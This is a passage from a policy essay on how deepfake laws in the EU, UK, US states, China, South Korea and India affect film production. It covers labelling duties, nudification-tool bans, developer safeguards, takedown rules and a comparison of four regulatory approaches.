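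A company that declines to sign the Code must still comply with the Act and should expect more questions from regulators about how it complies. Companies that sell other developers' models also have duties. When Runway offers ByteDance's Seedance model, it can rely on ByteDance's marks, but it remains responsible for whether those marks comply.

Effects houses may themselves be providers. If a company retrains an existing model and puts it into service under its own name, the European Commission treats the company as the provider of a new system. An effects house that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own artists could have to build marking into the tool, even if it never sells it.

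### Standard edits and unfinished shots

Providers don't have to mark output when the AI only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the material. The Commission's examples of exempt edits include small colour corrections, noise reduction, limited stabilisation, removing dust spots and filling in pixels to fit another screen shape. Providers must mark output when the AI replaces a face, or when it removes or inserts objects or people in a way that changes the meaning and substance of the content.

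The van falls somewhere in between. Removing it turns a present-day street into one from 1970, which is a substantial change if the video is meant to record the street, but hardly one if it is a scene in a drama. The model can't distinguish between these cases, so a provider of a general editing tool will probably find it easiest to mark everything, including many edits that the Act exempts.

Film productions also generate a great deal of material that no audience sees. The guidelines exempt output that stays within a closed production workflow, and name film and animation among their examples. Only the final output needs a mark. Three-dimensional meshes used to build a shot and rendered frames that no AI generated don't need one either. Of Jon Erwin's 18 versions of the Red Sea, the 17 left out of the final output need no mark if they stay within the production.

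This is sensible but difficult to apply. An online model has no information about which version the director will pick, and compositing software produces the finished shot later. The guidelines do not specify who should replace a mark that compositing has destroyed. A separate exemption for business tools covers production steps only if the output stays inside the company, which is awkward for a film that passes between several effects houses.

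Providers of systems on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Kling 4.0 had its full release in October and got no extra time. Seedance 2.5 went on sale on 31 July, so it qualified for the later deadline if ByteDance offered it in the EU from the start.

Deployers got no such transition, but the guidelines help films that were already in production. In the consultation draft published in May, the European Commission (2026) exempted deepfakes from retroactive labelling only if they were both made and released before 2 August. The July text requires only that they were made before that date. A de-aged face generated in July 2026 can therefore appear without a label in a film released in 2027.

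### When a film contains a deepfake

The Act requires that viewers be told about AI only if the result is a deepfake. It defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered footage that resembles something "existing", such as a person, a building or an event, and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Footage can meet this definition even if nobody intended to deceive viewers.

The Commission reads "existing" in the definition of a deepfake to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed, so an invented person like Tilly Norwood can be a deepfake without resembling anyone in particular. Things that defy the laws of nature don't count unless they could mislead.

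The other half of the definition, whether footage seems authentic, matters more for film. It depends on where people will see the footage and what they expect there. In paragraph 114 of the guidelines, the Commission considers background scenes, special effects and technical processing in standard film production unlikely to mislead an audience. It considers AI likely to mislead when it creates essential elements that affect how the audience perceives the work. The examples it lists are fully generated actors, replicas of living or dead actors, de-aging, simulated performances, and false representations of people or events in documentaries.

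The May draft included neither this passage nor the July text's example of real, unaltered actors performing in front of a generated background, which the Commission says is not a deepfake. These additions probably mean that most effects shots need no visible label. The collapsing building in *The Eternaut* resembles something that could exist, but it would now be unlikely to count as a deepfake because it is an effect in a science-fiction series.

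The reasoning is less convincing for de-aging. If people don't expect a fictional film to be authentic, they presumably don't expect an actor of 62 to have filmed his scenes at 30 either. The Commission's definition of authenticity partly answers this, because it includes how content was made and whether real people took part. By that definition, viewers may care whether an actor gave the performance even though the story is invented. This is a good reason to label a fully generated actor, but a weaker one to label the seven shots in which the actor performs every movement himself and the model only makes him look younger.

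The Commission expects deployers to consider the people likely to see the film, including children and others who may be easier to mislead, rather than an average viewer. But a producer does not have to plan for everyone who might later see a copied clip.

### Five shots

The test gives these results for five common kinds of shot, if the deployer has used AI to make each one since August:

| Shot | Resembles something that could exist? | Likely to seem authentic or truthful? | What viewers must be told |
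|---|---|---|---|
| A crowd extended to fill a stadium in a drama | Yes | Probably not | Nothing |
| A dragon | No | Not relevant | Nothing |
| A living actor made to look younger | Yes | Yes, according to the Commission | A light notice |
| A dead actor in a new fictional role | Yes | Yes, according to the Commission | A light notice |
| Invented archive footage in a documentary | Yes | Yes | A standard label |

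The provider's separate duty to mark the output can apply to all five. A generated dragon needs no on-screen notice, but the provider of the model that generated it still has to include a mark that software can detect.

The rules could treat a generated crowd differently in another film. Suppose an election documentary uses a model to fill the empty half of the hall at a candidate's rally. The technique is the same as for the stadium, but the size of the crowd is now a factual claim, so the Commission's background exception wouldn't apply.

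A generated dragon is easy to classify when the rest of the shot is ordinary fiction. If the shot also includes a digital replica of a dead actor, the replica is still a deepfake, even with the dragon in the scene.

Labelling rules treat a de-aged actor and a recreated dead actor the same way, although many people would find the recreation more troubling. The required notice discloses that a model produced the likeness, but not whether the dead actor's family agreed, which remains a matter for likeness laws.

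Invented archive footage gets the strictest treatment because a documentary is rarely "evidently" fictional. The July guidelines add that when a deepfake is both informative and creative, the informative side prevails and the standard label applies. Signatories to the Code must show an "AI" icon or an equivalent label at the start, after interruptions such as advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals. The Code also encourages them to keep the label on screen while the fake footage plays, which is when it would be most useful.

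Some documentary footage is harder to judge. Netflix's *The American Experiment* has 17 minutes of AI-enhanced material about the age of George Washington, which no reasonable viewer would think was filmed at the time. The Commission accepts that an AI-made background showing how glaciers retreated isn't a deepfake when it appears behind a science presenter. A producer could argue that a generated 18th-century battle is just as obviously an illustration. But paragraph 114 lists untruthful representations of events in documentaries without an exception for the distant past, and a viewer could easily believe that the battle scene shows where the troops stood.

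### Opening credits or end credits

For evidently artistic or fictional works, the deployer only has to disclose that the deepfake exists, in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. The Commission's examples include films and trailers, shown in a cinema or on a streaming service, with de-aged actors or replicas of dead ones.

Under Commitment 3 of the Code, signatories should use the icon or an equivalent label, place it in a way that suits the work, and keep it visible long enough for people to notice easily. The label can appear away from the altered element, such as a de-aged actor's face. A streaming service can show it beside the picture or in the menus, as long as viewers don't have to click to find it. A cinema can put the notice at the entrance or on the ticket, and a distributor can put it on a disc's packaging.

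The Code requires disclosure no later than the viewer's first exposure to the content with the deepfake, but gives "at the beginning/ end credits" as an example. The mention of end credits is confusing because the viewer has seen the whole film by the time they appear.

In its May draft, the European Commission stated that disclosure in the end credits does not comply with Article 50. It removed that sentence from the July text, which instead says that the timing of disclosure should take into account the special rules for creative works. Many producers probably still believe the May position applies, partly because law firms have repeated it. Orrick's August summary, for example, states that end credits alone do not comply, but the paragraph numbers it cites match the May draft.

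The Code appeared on 10 June, between the two versions, so the Commission may have deleted the sentence to avoid contradicting it. A producer could use this to argue that end credits alone are enough, but the argument is weak because Article 50 itself requires disclosure "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure", and neither the Code nor the guidelines can change the Act. The July guidelines also state that the timing rule applies to creative works "in any case".

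The safest reading is that end credits can add to an earlier notice but can't replace it. A production could put a short notice in the opening credits or on the film's page, and use the end credits to list the performances AI altered. The short notice would take a few seconds and reveal little of the plot.

The maximum fine for a labelling mistake is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so a production company with a turnover of €500,000 could owe at most €15,000.

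### New York's rule for advertisements

Since June 2026, New York law has required anyone who makes an advertisement to disclose conspicuously any synthetic performer they know it includes. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law covers computer-made figures that give the impression of a human performance but are not recognisable as any real performer. A replica of a star is instead covered by the state's likeness laws.

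The disclosure rule does not cover films. It also exempts advertisements for films, television programmes, video games and similar works, as long as they use the synthetic performer in a way that is consistent with the work. If a generated bartender appears in a film, the trailer can show her without a disclosure, but an advertisement for a real brand of whisky can't. If the studio invents a second bartender who appears only in the trailer, it has to disclose that she is synthetic.

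The EU would require a light notice for the film as well, because the Commission treats fully generated actors as likely to mislead. New York's law is easier for a producer to follow. An advertisement uses an apparent person to sell something, and a viewer may reasonably want to know that the satisfied customer does not exist. But the law does not help audiences who want to know whether a film's leading actress is human, or actors who hope such a notice would discourage studios from replacing them.

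### China, South Korea and India

China has the most mechanical rules. Since 1 September 2025, services that generate realistic video have had to add a visible label to the opening picture and near the player, along with hidden metadata identifying the service. The accompanying technical standard requires the label to last at least two seconds and its text to be at least 5% of the picture's shorter side in height, which is 54 pixels in a frame 1,080 pixels high. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and label videos they suspect are synthetic, even if they find none.

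The Chinese rules have no separate regime for art or fiction, but they let a user ask a service for a file without the visible label. The service must first explain that the user is now responsible for labelling, and must keep a record for at least six months. Film editors need this option because a shot with text burned into it is useless for compositing. The finished work must still carry a label when someone publishes it online.

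South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's rules. Companies that offer generative AI must disclose that its output is AI-generated, with a clearer notice for realistic fakes. For artistic or creative works, they can give the notice in a way that doesn't interfere with showing or enjoying the work.

The Korean duties apply to businesses that provide AI products and services. Under the government's guidance, a film company that only uses these products counts as a user and has no labelling duty of its own. The film with the de-aged actor may therefore need a notice in Paris but not in Seoul. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

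In India, the duty to label falls on online intermediaries, including platforms and services that let people make synthetic content. A draft from October 2025 would have required a label covering at least 10% of the picture, which would have been unreasonable on a film poster. The final rules of February 2026 require only that the label be prominent. Services must also attach permanent metadata where feasible, and large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers.

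The Indian rules exempt routine editing done in good faith, such as colour adjustment and noise reduction, but have no general exception for fiction. A trailer with a de-aged actor could therefore need a prominent label on a video platform even if the film carries no label in cinemas. This is harder on independent filmmakers, who rely on such platforms for release, than on studios that can open in cinemas.

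### What labels do to belief and enjoyment

Viewers may still be influenced by a video they know is fake, although lawmakers often assume they will ignore it. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first saw a warning that the video was fake. Most participants still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning.

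The psychologists couldn't rule out that the wording of the task encouraged people to use the video, since participants had little other information. Still, the result suggests that a notice may not make invented archive footage harmless. A documentary with a fake confession could leave viewers thinking the person is guilty, even with an icon in the corner.

Experiments on text give mixed results. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, from 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. But when Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested AI-written policy arguments on 1,601 Americans, labelling the author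 as an AI or as a human expert made no significant difference to how persuasive the arguments were, although nearly 95% of those who saw such a label believed it. The arguments shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average.

The two studies are compatible if a label makes people doubt a bare claim more than an argument they can assess. Film differs from both, and only one of these three studies, Clark and Lewandowsky's, used video. It would be unwise to assume a label will do much to correct a vivid scene.

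Altay and Gilardi also found that people distrusted the labelled headlines because they assumed an AI had written them entirely by itself. Viewers could make the same mistake about a film with one de-aged actor if its only notice is the letters "AI". The EU's optional icons partly address this by having one version for generated material and another for modified material. According to the European Commission, tests in several EU countries found that people noticed all the designs, but that explicit wording such as "modified" was significantly clearer. The Code doesn't give the figures. It encourages deployers to specify what the AI changed, such as a face.

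Labels can affect enjoyment as well. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people paintings that were all made by an AI model, and randomly labelled each as the work of a human or an AI. In two studies with about 150 people each, participants rated the paintings labelled as human-made more highly for liking, beauty, profundity and worth.

This supports filmmakers who say that a notice alone can harm a film. But the loss is probably smaller for a mostly conventional film, because its cast and script have two hours to win viewers over, while a painting with an AI label has no other apparent author. A lower rating also isn't necessarily a mistake. If someone values a performance partly because a person gave it, learning that nobody did is a good reason to value it less.

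Labelling only some videos may also change how people see the rest. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed this for false news in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In their first experiment, with 5,271 people, warnings on some false headlines made participants more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. If viewers come to expect a label on every synthetic video, an unlabelled fake may look more convincing than it does today.

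### The case for one label

Filmmakers can object that the EU's rule singles out a technology. A production can use make-up or traditional effects to make an actor look 30 years younger without telling viewers, but it must disclose the use of a generative model to get the same picture. Viewers know the same amount about the actor's age in either case. If they respond to labels as Bellaiche's participants did, the notice penalises productions for using the cheaper tool, which independent filmmakers are most likely to need.

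They can also point out that the duty mostly binds people who weren't trying to deceive anyone. The AI Act doesn't cover purely personal use. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. Article 50 doesn't require that person to label them, though other laws may prohibit the content. A solo filmmaker who regularly earns money from AI films does have that duty.

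In *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems Article 50 of the AI Act*, a paper on a technology trade association's website, Barata Mir (2025) argues for flexibility across Article 50's requirements. The lighter regime for film already provides much of that flexibility. One notice before a two-hour film is a much smaller burden than the oversized label California demanded for Christopher Kohls's parody.

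Supporters of uniform labels reply that viewers can't be expected to learn a different system for each medium. Someone scrolling through videos has a second or two to decide what they are looking at, and can recognise a familiar icon in its usual place much faster than they can read a line of credits. Exceptions also create disputes about who qualifies. A video's maker can claim that a fake speech by a politician is satire or that an invented interview is drama. Requiring the same label on every realistic synthetic video would avoid those disputes.

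Clips strengthen this case. The invented television interview in the Ruth Vale film needs only a light notice, because the film is plainly a drama. But if someone posts the interview on its own, the clip loses the notice, and its smeared videotape colours make it look like a real recording. A label in the picture would at least stay on the clip until someone cropped it out.

Even so, putting an icon over every synthetic shot in a drama does not seem worthwhile. It would interrupt the film for everyone who watches it as intended, in order to protect people who see a clip without its context, and Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that even a clear warning would protect those people only partly. The case for a visible label is much stronger in documentaries, where the intended audience itself could be misled. Showing one during the invented footage does little harm there, and an honest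 filmmaker has no good reason to object.

A uniform rule makes more sense for marks that only software reads. These marks don't affect enjoyment, so there is little reason to exempt fiction, and a platform that detects one in the Vale clip could add a label when the clip appears without the film. This works only if the mark remains after compositing, regrading and compression. A production could solve much of the problem by adding a new mark to each finished shot that contains a deepfake, but Article 50 puts the marking duty on the provider and does not clearly require the production to do this.

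## Restricting the tools, the users or the distribution

Labelling a sexual deepfake does not take it offline. Lawmakers who want to stop such videos can restrict the tools that make them, limit who may use those tools, or punish people who publish the videos and require their removal. Some of these measures barely affect film, while others would prevent filmmakers from creating effects that every performer involved has agreed to.

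| Restriction | Position at the start of December 2026 | Effect on a film production |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on tools made for sexual fakes | In force in the EU and UK; a court temporarily blocked Minnesota's in October | Little, unless the film has nude effects |
| Safeguards that developers must build in | In force in the EU for intimate material; part of a defence in the UK | Some refused love scenes |
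| Block on generating real people | Mostly company policy | Stops de-aging and stunt faces, even with consent |
| Fuller access for professionals | Proposal | Depends on who qualifies |
| Limits on open-weight release | Proposal, though some laws cover models adapted for abuse | Effects houses lose models they can retrain |
| Offences and takedowns for publication | In force in the US and partly in the UK | Little, except when a platform removes a lawful clip |

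### Bans on nudification tools

A nudification tool makes a clothed person in a picture look naked. Few people need one for a lawful purpose, but a film can need the same edit, which complicates a ban. Suppose an actress signs a contract that describes a nude scene, but would rather not film it naked. She performs in underwear, and an effects house uses a generative model to replace her body with a synthetic nude one.

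The shot is lawful under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), whose ban exempts material made with the depicted person's explicit consent. The European Union expects companies that sell tools designed for such shots to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. The law firm Cooley notes that systems already on the market get no exemption. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new ban, so companies still have little official guidance.

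British law puts more of the burden on the effects house. Under the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, making, adapting or supplying a generator of fake intimate images has been a crime since 29 June, with up to three years in prison. Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use, but they don't have to prove a lack of consent or a bad motive. The defendant then has to prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. The government's human-rights memorandum, the Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), argues that this is fair because the defendant knows what steps it took. An effects house should be able to prove this if it has a signed contract and a tool that only its own artists can open, but it might not if it relied on a phone call with an agent.

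Minnesota's *H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who controls a website or program to let users "nudify" an identifiable person, with a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The law doesn't mention consent. It exempts tools that require the user's "technical skill", meaning substantial individual skill and judgement. Fitting a synthetic body under a moving face probably takes that much skill. But if an independent filmmaker gets the same shot from a one-click app, the app's owner is liable even though the actress agreed. The exemption also protects tools used for abuse, if they require enough skill. And because models keep getting easier to use, a tool that is exempt now may later lose its exemption.

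xAI, which makes Grok, sued in July 2026. It argues that the law restricts protected speech, while the state calls the law narrowly tailored, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). The US Justice Department sided with xAI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. A judge refused an emergency order because xAI had waited nearly three months to ask for one, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The judge refused a longer injunction in September, mainly for the same reason (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Then, in early October, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the ban, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos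 in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

Other states can learn little from the lower court's rulings about whether such a ban is constitutional, because the rulings were mostly about delay. A consent exception would weaken the argument that the law covers too much, and victims would be just as well protected. Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at the operators of such tools, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, so the question will come up again.

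Support for careful drafting extends beyond industry. In its policy brief *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), the civil-society group AlgorithmWatch welcomed the EU ban but asked lawmakers to protect legitimate uses, define consent precisely and specify who is liable.

### Safeguards and liability for developers

General video models aren't designed to undress people, but many could do it. The EU therefore has a second test, under which a provider breaks the ban if sexual fakes are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The law's recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently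 unlikely.

A film production can still use a model with poor safeguards to remove a parked van from a shot, because the ban on use applies only to someone who sets out to make the prohibited material. The production would notice the rule mainly when the model refused a prompt.

How often that happens depends partly on the penalty. Suppose a developer earns 10 cents on each clip and would owe $500,000, Minnesota's maximum, for an unlawful one. Refusing is then the cheaper choice whenever

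chance that the clip is unlawful > 0.10 / 500,000 = 1 in 5 million

No filter can be that certain about a love scene, so the developer would refuse every one. A court might impose a much smaller penalty, but a cautious company won't count on it. The EU and UK rules reduce this problem because a developer with good safeguards isn't liable for every failure, so it has a reason to improve its filter rather than just refuse more.

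Even a good filter can block more lawful requests than abusive ones. Suppose it receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are abusive. If it catches 95% of the abuse and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, it blocks 950 abusive requests and 9,990 lawful ones. At that rate, a film like *Catacombs*, which took 3,229 generations, would get about 32 refusals. That would be a nuisance for most films, but in a war film or a drama about abuse, the refusals would cluster in the most important scenes. Both filmmakers and abusers can rephrase a refused prompt.

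British ministers can now extend developers' duties without a new Act, by making regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content (Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*). In the US, a federal bill called the DEFIANCE Act targets individuals instead. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). The bill would let victims sue people who knowingly produce, distribute or solicit sexual fakes, and its House sponsors called for a vote nine days after the Senate passed it (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026)).

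### ControlAI's case for the whole supply chain

ControlAI, a group that now campaigns mainly on the risks of superintelligent AI, wants much broader liability than any of these laws impose. It worked on deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024, and 64 UK legislators endorsed its policy, according to its *Campaign against Deepfakes*.

In *Combatting deepfakes*, Miotti and Wasil (2024) describe a supply chain that begins with a few companies that develop models, give people access to them or rent out computing power, and ends with billions of people who could make a deepfake. They argue that a law aimed only at those people will fail because victims often can't identify the culprit. In 2023, more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. According to press reports, the girls did not know who was responsible or whether the pictures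 still existed.

Repeat offenders are another reason to involve the companies. In January 2024, more than 100 fake videos of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, promoted an investment scam on social media and may have reached 400,000 people. The group behind them had run a similar scam months earlier. If the model's provider had been required to cut the group off after the first scam, the second would have been harder to carry out.

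Miotti and Wasil would make creating and spreading deepfakes a crime and let victims sue. Developers would be liable for negligence unless they took reasonable steps to stop their models from producing sexual or fraudulent fakes, and they would have to show that users couldn't easily get around those steps. They would also have to guarantee that their training data contained no illegal material. In 2023, researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train popular image models, and its publisher withdrew it. Miotti and Wasil object that the withdrawal was voluntary.

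Companies that provide models or computing power would have to verify their users, watch for abuse and cut off offenders. Users would access models through an API, which lets them send requests while the model stays on the provider's servers. The paper compares this to the rules that require banks to check their customers and report suspected money laundering. It also cites satellite navigation chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons. ControlAI thinks most AI users would lose nothing from its proposal, just as drivers lose nothing from the limit on these chips.

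On this view, labels are no substitute for restrictions. A woman shown in a sexual deepfake can feel humiliated even if the video opens with a disclaimer, and a determined abuser can remove a watermark.

ControlAI wants to ban deepfakes without ending AI filmmaking. Its *Campaign Statement* calls most AI-generated media "beneficial and innocuous". ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) excludes satire, memes and parody from its definition of a deepfake. It also cites a poll in which 86% of people in the UK supported a ban and 5% opposed it, though people who want to ban deepfakes may not want identity checks for video software. Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* lists SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, among the supporters of a related American campaign.

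Lawmakers have since adopted parts of this approach. Miotti and Wasil complained that an earlier British bill might require proof of intent, which would let a supplier claim that its undressing app was for consenting adults. The test in the 2026 Act is what a reasonable person would think. The EU's safeguards duty also makes developers responsible for foreseeable misuse, but only for sexual material.

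The main problem for film in Miotti and Wasil's proposal is its definition of a deepfake as AI-made material, created without consent, that a reasonable person would mistake for real. That could include the invented television interview in the film about Ruth Vale, whose estate refused permission. The definition's exclusion lists satire and parody but not drama. ControlAI's campaign statement has a better definition for film, because it covers only fakes created for sexual imagery, fraud or undermining democracy.

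Studios won't want computing companies to monitor the footage on their servers, because effects houses rent those servers to process unreleased films. The companies could check customers' identities instead, as banks do, without looking at the footage. But an identity check wouldn't show what a customer is generating, so the companies would usually learn of abuse only after a complaint.

### Blocks on real people

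A developer that fears liability for deepfakes can refuse to generate any identifiable person. Companies have already tried partial versions of this. When OpenAI launched Sora in December 2024, it let only some users upload footage of people. The others could not upload a shot of an actor, even one who had consented by contract. In March 2024, Midjourney blocked requests for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump ahead of the US election, which stopped jokes as well as disinformation.

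Filmmakers object that the model can recognise a famous face but can't check the actor's contract. A full block on famous faces would stop a studio from de-aging the 62-year-old actor or replacing his stand-in's face, although he agreed to both. It would still allow invented performers, so it might encourage studios to replace actors with them instead of paying actors for replicas.

Supporters can reply that tools could check for consent. Sora 2's app let people record themselves and then choose who could use their likeness. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to get the separate consent of the person being edited. Both ideas could work for a living actor, with some changes. A studio would need consent that the actor couldn't withdraw halfway through production, and the tool would have to match a man of 62 to a photograph taken when he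 was 30.

Consent checks don't work for satirists, since a politician is unlikely to approve a video that mocks him. If a tool requires permission for every real face, the people depicted get a veto that courts have refused to give them over films and cartoons.

### Who would count as a professional

One compromise is to block the public from using these tools on real faces but give verified professionals fuller access. Studios could still use them for effects, and a teenager would find it harder to make a fake nude of a classmate. But whoever runs the scheme has to decide who counts as a professional, and each obvious test excludes some filmmakers.

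A test based on union contracts would admit most Hollywood productions but exclude much independent film. A test based on past credits would exclude beginners, who may benefit most from cheap tools. Requiring a registered company with insurance would admit more people, but registration and insurance cost money. Kévin Mendiboure's model fees for *Catacombs* may have been as low as $200, in which case a $500 verification fee would have more than tripled them. The maker of *Next Floor* works under a pseudonym and might refuse verification. Political satirists in authoritarian countries have better reasons to stay anonymous, and civil-liberties groups are right to worry about a list of everyone allowed to make videos of politicians.

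Professionals can also abuse these tools. An effects artist with full access at work could make a sexual video of a colleague, and the provider might trust the account more because it belonged to a known company.

Minnesota's exemption depends on technical skill rather than occupation, but skill is a poor guide to intentions. Checking the project would be better than checking the person. A filmmaker could upload a signed release for each real face and be allowed to use the tool only on those faces, with a named person liable if a release is forged. Mendiboure could use such a system as easily as Netflix. The system would still need a separate route for satire and for films about people who refuse consent, perhaps with a human reviewer, and that route would be slower and easier to abuse.

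### Limits on open-weight models

None of these checks works on a model that people can download and alter. Miotti and Wasil point out that nobody can withdraw software once people have it, so they want access to go through an API. In practice, that requirement would end the open release of any video model good enough to make convincing fakes, unless its developer found safeguards that users couldn't remove.

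If open models could no longer be distributed, film would lose models it can modify, as well as a cheap alternative to commercial tools. Go-with-the-Flow and VOID both build on the open model CogVideoX. Both required retraining the model and changing its inputs, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. These are research projects and don't show how many finished shots depend on open models. But effects houses have the same reasons to want an open model, and running one themselves also lets them keep their footage in-house.

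Campaigners can answer that a few effects houses could get the model weights under a licence that forbids sharing them. That would work for Netflix, but a small studio or a university might wait months for a licence. Each extra copy would also make a leak more likely.

The stronger objection is that capable models are already on many people's computers. A ban on new releases wouldn't remove them, so at first it would hurt filmmaking considerably and prevent little abuse. Its benefit would grow only if the old models came to look dated and developers in other countries stopped releasing new ones. The old video models may already be good enough for abuse, since a sexual fake can humiliate someone without being in 4K resolution.

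Existing laws mostly target people who adapt open models for abuse. The UK offence covers anyone who "adapts" a tool to generate intimate images, which can include someone who retrains a general model and shares the result. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes a further offence for AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. That offence carries up to five years in prison but did not take effect as soon as the Act passed.

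The EU's position on the original developer is less clear. The test is whether a model can produce sexual fakes without "significant technical modification". A developer probably fails it if a user only has to delete a filter, but has a good defence if the user has to retrain the model on thousands of pictures. Many cases will fall between the two, such as a small add-on file that someone else made and anyone can install in a minute. Under the recitals, what corrections are reasonable after misuse also depends partly on how the developer released the model, including whether the release was open source. An effects house can keep using such a model lawfully in the meantime.

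### Punishing publication and removing it

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act restricts distribution instead of tools. According to Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the law, signed on 19 May 2025, criminalises "knowingly publishing" real or synthetic intimate images without consent. For fakes of adults, the publication must also cause harm or be intended to, and the offence doesn't cover matters of public concern. Because the actress agreed to her synthetic nude scene, her film isn't at risk.

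The second part took effect on 19 May 2026. A platform that hosts users' content must remove an intimate image and any identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (Inside Privacy). Platforms that don't comply face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule and has opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or have no process for making them (FTC, 2026).

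Netflix's own catalogue isn't covered, because the Act leaves out services that mainly show material they have chosen themselves. But a trailer or clip on a video platform is covered. Someone who dislikes the film could report the actress's love scene, and the platform would have two days to work out whether she had consented. Most platforms will probably remove the clip, because they risk a large penalty if they wrongly keep it, while the Act protects them if they remove a lawful clip in good faith.

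The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned of this before the Act passed, objecting that the removal rule covers more material than the criminal offence and that the short deadline would push platforms towards automated filters. The Act also has no procedure for a filmmaker to contest a removal, unlike the federal bill on digital replicas.

Victims' groups make a good case for fast removal, because a sexual fake can spread across many sites in a day, while most film clips can wait a few days for a decision. That justifies removing a clip before reviewing it, but it doesn't justify denying the filmmaker an appeal. Congress could require platforms to restore a clip promptly once the filmmaker submits the performer's signed consent, and could penalize false statements by either side.

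The UK has gone further in two ways. It is now a crime to create a fake intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody publishes it (Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*). The Crime and Policing Act also requires companies to remove such images within 48 hours and stop people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). These laws cover only intimate images, so other laws have to cover a fake speech by a candidate or a fake call from an executive.

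### Eight cases under four rules

The rules are easier to compare when they face the same cases. The first three cases below are lawful:

- A studio makes a consenting actor look younger.
- A film crew fills a battle scene with generated soldiers who resemble nobody in particular.
- A comedian makes an obvious joke video of a serving politician.

The fourth is disputed. A studio gives a dead star a new fictional role against the family's wishes.

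The other four are abuses:

- Someone posts a sexual deepfake of a colleague.
- A fraudster imitates an executive on a video call.
- A campaigner posts a fake clip of a candidate admitting to bribery.
- Someone reposts the battle scene, without the film's notice, as footage of a real massacre.

The four rules are simplified. The first bars every tool from generating identifiable real people. The second requires a person's consent to show others a realistic replica of them, except in expressive works that aren't sexually explicit and don't pass as real recordings. The third requires anyone who generates and shows realistic synthetic video to label it. The fourth makes it a crime to publish non-consensual sexual synthetic video, or to publish synthetic video of an invented event while knowingly presenting it as real in order to do serious harm.

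| Case | Block on real likenesses | Consent, with exception | Label duty | Harmful publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised de-aging | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Battle crowd | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Political satire | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Unlicensed dead performer | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sexual deepfake | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
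| Fraudulent video call | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Fabricated election clip | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Film scene reposted as news | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| **Lawful uses stopped** | **2 of 3** | **0 of 3** | **0 of 3** | **0 of 3** |
| **Abuses missed** | **1 of 4** | **1 of 4** | **2 of 4** | **1 of 4** |

The block harms lawful work the most and catches no more abuses than the consent rule. The label duty doesn't catch the sexual deepfake, because a labelled one complies, or the reposted battle, because the person who reposted it didn't generate anything. The publication offence doesn't catch the video call, because the fraudster didn't publish anything, though ordinary fraud law covers that case. Together, the consent rule and the publication offence catch all four abuses without stopping any of the three lawful uses.

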